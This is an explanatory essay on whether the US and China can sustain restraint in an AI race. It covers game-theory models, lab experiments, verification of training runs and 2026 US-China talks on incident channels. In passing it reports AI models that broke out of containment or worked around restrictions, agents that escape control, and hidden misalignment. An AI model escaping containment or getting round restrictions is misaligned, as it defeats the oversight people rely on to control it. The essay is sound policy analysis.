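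Whether companies can keep pacing depends heavily on how soon they see each other's progress. In the basic version, two tied companies at the threshold can keep pacing whenever both would be better off pacing than racing, because if one speeds up, the other immediately does the same. The game therefore never becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before its rival sees it. A company that speeds up in secret can build a lead during that time and keep it after its rival responds, so pacing may fail even when both companies prefer it to racing.

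The next table applies their formulas to the values above, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster past the threshold | Longest wait for safety that tied companies accept | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 1.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 9% | 2.8 years | 14 years |

In this example, permanent secrecy doubles the danger needed to sustain restraint, from 5 percent a year to 10. Above 10 percent, states keep pacing however long progress stays hidden. Restraint depends less on inspection as the danger rises, which is consistent with the earlier finding that it takes less punishment to restrain a more fearful state.

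Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but states differ from the companies in their model. The companies lose only their profits in a disaster, while a state could lose its population, which should make it more cautious. But a company that falls behind in the model can still respond by racing. If a state's covert project wins a decisive strategic advantage before anyone notices, its rivals will respond too late to punish it. The comparison between racing and pacing probably applies to governments too, but the reassuring delays in the table do not, because the result for a state depends on whether others discover the project before it succeeds.

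### Proving that a state has stopped

A state that does hold back also has to convince its rival that it has done so. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that can each stop developing for good. When both see every move, they stop no later than the point at which a company would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. If news of a stop travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. In one version, endless racing becomes self-sustaining if the rate at which companies notice a stop is below

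rα / (λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate, λ is the rate of disaster, and α and β have the same meaning as before. Fudenberg and Koh's own example has a discount rate of 10 percent, an α of 0.5, a β of 0.25 and a λ of 1. If a unit of time is a year, the companies can get stuck in an endless race only if a stop takes more than 15 years to notice on average. That sounds undemanding, but the example has a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Less danger would call for faster news.

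Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Faster news can now do harm, because a company loses less by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If both companies reason this way, neither stops. If each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years, and they can stop one after the other when it takes less than about seven months. If the delay falls between those two lengths, they race until disaster.

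It is harder for a government to prove that it has no secret AI program than for a company to show that it has closed a public one. If the government is good at hiding programs, a rival's failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

### An unknown danger threshold

Companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the danger starts. Nobody knows this for AI, and an experiment about climate change suggests that this could matter. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put people in groups of ten and let each contribute chips to a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, contributions fell sharply, and most groups failed to reach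 even 100, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the incentive to contribute. If a group knows the threshold and is one chip short, the last chip saves each member €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the person who gives it, while the more expensive chips cost €1. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that cooperation held up only when the uncertainty was small.

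An unknown threshold does not always prevent restraint, however. Each step adds only a small chance of disaster, so people stop only if the loss is large enough for that chance to matter. In the experiment, a loss of more than €100 would have made even the expensive chips worth giving once the pool had reached 100. The hidden threshold in the earlier AI example likewise deterred only the more fearful state. Each of the ten people in the experiment could also hope that the other nine would pay. With only two governments, it would be harder for either to leave the restraint to the other.

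### How people play a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something closer to an AI race. They paired people online to play rival companies, and 340 finished. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points but might lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

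Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe, though they chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10 percent. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the statistics and the discussion both support the one reported here.) People's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so.

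The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In some analyses, players who were behind took more risks, but mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was barely statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed.

The game's rules may partly explain the risk-taking. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against such a rival would win the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7 percent, even at the 60 percent maximum, and could expect about 103 points. The game therefore strongly rewards a small violation, like the ones in the previous section that fear did not prevent.

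*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same games, mainly to compare people with AI models. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, and winners did so 16 percentage points more often than losers. The paper also grouped players by behavior. About half started aggressively and tended to copy their rival, while 39 percent started cautiously. The groups overlapped a good deal, but their differences suggest that a government cannot assume its rival reasons as it does.

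These players risked only their own winnings, and a loser never suffered a setback. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about fear of a shared catastrophe, and better evidence that people match what they see a rival do. Secrecy would change this, because the other side would be neither provoked by a hidden violation nor reassured by honest restraint.

### Which conditions survive secrecy

| Condition that favors restraint | Effect of secrecy |
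|---|---|
| The danger is so great that slowing down pays even if the rival races | Small, because the state does not need to see its rival |
| A state that races will soon face a rival that races too | Removes the threat until someone discovers the project |
| Each state can see that the other is holding back | Removes the reassurance, since neither can prove it has no hidden project |
| Both know where the danger begins | Weakens it, because a covert project does not publish its failures |
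| One state knows it is far ahead | Leaves the cheater's knowledge intact but hides the gap from its rival |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is moderate, because restraint then depends on each state being able to see whether the other is holding back, and to respond. Inspectors can restore some of this visibility. If they confirm that neither side has a hidden project, they reduce the fear that drives Tan's race. They can do this without publishing how capable each side's permitted systems are. Publishing that could show two closely matched states that a little less caution would put them ahead.

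## Making the danger credible to both sides, and what safety progress does to restraint

Inspectors can show a government that its rival is holding back, but not that the rival fears losing control of AI. Two governments that both have this fear could still break an agreement, because neither is sure the other shares it.

Take the trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, so that each state complies only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to comply. State A is worried about AI and sees a 70 percent chance that B is worried too. But A expects a worried B to comply only if B believes that A is worried, and A puts the chance of that at 60 percent. A therefore sees only a 42 percent chance that B will comply, and cheats. If B reasons the same way, both cheat, although both are worried and would have preferred to comply. If A could be certain that B knew of its fear,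 its estimate would rise to 70 percent and it would comply. (If mutual restraint were worth 10, as in Katzke and Futerman's version, A would comply despite these doubts.)

A fact is common knowledge if each side knows it, knows the other knows it, and so on. Private messages are a poor way to create it. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed two players who confirm a plan through messages that occasionally get lost. The sender of the last confirmation can't be sure it arrived, and Rubinstein showed that perfectly rational players might never act on the plan, however many messages got through. Real governments don't require that much certainty, but an event that both sides watch together is still better than a message, because neither has to wonder what the other saw.

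### Why governments dismiss a rival's warning

A state that is behind in AI gains if the state ahead slows down, so American officials can explain Xi Jinping's calls for human control without believing that he fears losing control of AI. Chinese observers are just as suspicious of American motives. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

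A government is more convincing when it admits its own failure than when it warns about AI in general. Reporting that its own model escaped embarrasses the government and exposes a weakness, so it has less reason to invent the story. A warning is also more credible from the state that is ahead, since that state would lose most from a slowdown. American warnings should in principle be more credible in Beijing than Chinese ones are in Washington, but President Trump plays down the danger, and the commentators in Asia Times did not accept that America was comfortably ahead.

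### Ways to show both sides the danger

| Method | What it could show | What a rival might learn | Whether rivals have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | The same failure, to both sides at once | What the tested model can do | For nuclear weapons |
| Incident reports | That control fails in real use | Weaknesses, and how advanced the system is | The US and China agreed on a channel in 2026 |
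| Scientific assessments | What experts from both countries accept | Little, if they use published research | Yes |
| Exchanges between scientists | What the other side's experts believe | Technical know-how | Yes, mostly unofficially |
| Limited monitoring | Whether a large training run is under way | How much computing power a state can mobilize | Not for AI |

The best precedent for a joint test is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that it helped advance arms control agreements. But the experiment tested measuring instruments, and both sides already knew the bombs were dangerous. A joint AI test would have to demonstrate the danger itself. Scientists could do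 this by running the hidden-goal experiments described earlier with auditors from each country.

The two countries could test a model that anyone can download, which would reveal nothing about either country's best systems. Skeptical officials might then blame the result on a weak model. A test on a frontier model would be harder to dismiss, but it would show the rival what the model could do. American and British government institutes have tested AI together, but their countries are allies and had less to hide from each other.

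Incident reports have the advantage of describing real failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of models that broke out of containment or worked around restrictions, and Chinese officials can read them. Public reports create common knowledge better than confidential ones, but they are riskier because a full account of how a model escaped could help hackers or expose a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

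Scientific assessments reveal the least to a rival. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, draws on experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's. Its first edition, published in January 2025, found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. An honest assessment may therefore create common knowledge of the uncertainty instead of the danger. That could still help, because a government that knows its rival is unsure has less reason to think the rival is confident enough to cheat.

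Scientists from the two countries have many chances to compare views. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A government can learn from these contacts what the other side's scientists believe, but this is useful only if it thinks the other side's leaders listen to those scientists.

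Limited monitoring would give each state evidence about the other's behavior, but not about the danger of losing control. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. A joint technical office would check records from the chips, and neither side would have to limit what it built. Each would be less afraid of a surprise and so have less reason to race as a precaution.

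The records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and where a country is short of computing power. Better AI would extract more from the same data, including data stored years earlier. Daley expects a damaging cycle in which fear of spying leads each state to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. In a similar dispute in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

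Daley also points out that a state expecting a lasting monopoly from a large lead would have no incentive to give its rival early warning. A covert project is most tempting in that situation, so monitoring of this kind may be hardest to negotiate when it would be most useful. Daley recommends testing the monitoring technology in short exercises that could begin separately in each country or unofficially. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests before governments agreed to ban them, but the work took two decades.

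### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The US and Chinese governments resumed talks under Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators took charge of the subject. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the earlier round was run as diplomacy and scientific exchange, while the new talks are likely to lean toward trade-related issues such as export controls.

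Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York on September 20, and that their teams also discussed AI. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November and hoped to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's report on the planned talks (2026).

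The results of the Washington summit followed within a week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The text from China's State Council is almost identical, but it refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House had said both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

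Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The White House also set a limit on the talks. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

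Accounts of the November agenda overlapped, but the Chinese one went further. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Its post called for shared definitions of major risks and serious loss of control, and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report them. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the alert channel, but not penalties.

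Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterward Bessent announced their understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate meeting of the dialogue that month, so it is unclear whether one took place. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

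So far the agreement commits each government to talk and to set up a channel. It does not limit what either may build, or require either to open a laboratory to inspection, test a model or report any particular event. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls it a good first step but points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

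A channel for reporting accidents would be least useful for a covert project, because using it would reveal the project. A state might keep quiet until the accident was too large to hide, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl. A promise of leniency would encourage the state to report sooner, but would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

### Restraint that lasts only as long as the danger

Even if both governments fear losing control and each knows the other does, progress in AI safety could undo their restraint. Better alignment methods lower the loss-of-control risk r without changing the break-even risk, so a state that once had good reason to comply may come to prefer cheating.

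The next table uses the worked example again, with a harm ratio of 10 and a break-even risk of 5.5 percent. The third column gives the chance of discovery that would make cheating no better than complying. The last column gives the chance that a project ends in loss of control if the state starts one.

| Loss-of-control risk (r) | Value of cheating | Chance of discovery needed | Chance the project ends in loss of control |
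|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.40 | None | 5% |
| 10% | −0.13 | None | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.01 | 53% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.12 | 69% | 0.3% |

If the risk of losing control is 10 percent, this state would comply even if nobody could find its secret project. At 1 percent, inspectors need a better than two-in-three chance of finding the project to deter the state. The required chance never rises above about 71 percent, because at that level the penalty alone is enough to deter it. Safety progress therefore need not destroy an agreement, but inspections have to improve before the fear of losing control fades.

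Safer projects also do less harm if states cheat. A state with a harm ratio of 1 would go ahead at a risk of either 20 or 5 percent, so safety progress doesn't change its decision but cuts the chance of disaster from 5 to 1.3 percent. The more fearful state in the table would hold back at a risk of 10 percent but start a project at 5 percent, creating a 1.3 percent chance of loss of control that would not otherwise exist. For a fearful state, a little safety progress can therefore be worse than none. Lowering the risk further, to 1 percent, removes most of that new danger.

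However, this defense of safety progress applies only to loss of control. When the risk of losing control is 1 percent, a covert project in the example has about a 25 percent chance of giving the state a decisive advantage that it controls. Other countries might consider that nearly as bad as a disaster, and no alignment method would protect them from it.

The worst case is a method that makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose a new method lowers the true risk from 20 to 15 percent, but leaders believe it has fallen to 3 percent. They start the project, which has almost a 4 percent chance of ending in loss of control. Better tests for hidden misalignment could have the opposite effect and restore a justified fear.

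### Safety gains spent on speed

A state that has already decided to cheat may use better safety methods partly to finish sooner. In the earlier model of a hidden project, with a discovery rate of 0.3 a year and a harm ratio of 1, the state works on safety for two years and accepts a 19 percent risk of losing control. If better methods doubled the speed of safety progress, the same two years would lower that risk to 7 percent. But the state does best by stopping after about a year and a half, with a 12 percent risk, because each extra month also risks discovery. The better methods make the project safer and raise its value to the state from 0.35 to 0.50.

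Economists call this risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues examined the trade-off in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. If developers trade enough of a safety gain for performance, safety research could leave the world no safer, or even less safe. In the hidden-project example, each project still ends up safer, but the higher value of a project could tempt more states to start one.

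In a related model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, both the winner and the losers of a race contribute to overall safety. Weaker competitors then take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. But every competitor also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it is tempted to rely on the others. The second effect is stronger, so total risk rises. Where losers can also cause a disaster, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest concentrating on the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. That advice is awkward to follow under an agreement, because the state closest to dangerous AI may be the one secretly cheating.

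### What rivals can safely share

During the Cold War, the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and they made an accident less likely without making the bombs more powerful. Alignment methods are harder to separate from capability. Training AI models on human feedback, for instance, made them both safer and more useful. A state that wants dominance also needs its AI to obey it, so a method that solves the control problem removes one of the main obstacles to winning.

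Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in sharing safety research with a rival. Sharing could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, give the rival an opening for sabotage (such as a hidden flaw in software both sides use), or expose secrets. Tests for whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons, for example, may involve classified knowledge. The researchers find that work on verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

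Verification research is also the safest choice for deterrence. It makes cheating less attractive because it raises the chance of discovering a covert project and does little to lower r. Shared protocols, such as common procedures for containing a dangerous model, could help a hidden project as well as an open one. Alignment methods would help the hidden project most, because it has few outside experts to consult.

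Governments would probably be wrong to keep alignment methods secret to preserve the fear of losing control. Secrecy would make permitted AI systems less safe, along with any project that a less fearful state started anyway. It would also preserve very little restraint at present, because President Trump and his advisers do not seem to fear American AI enough to hold back. The argument for secrecy would be stronger if both governments came to fear their own systems while inspectors still had little chance of finding a hidden project.
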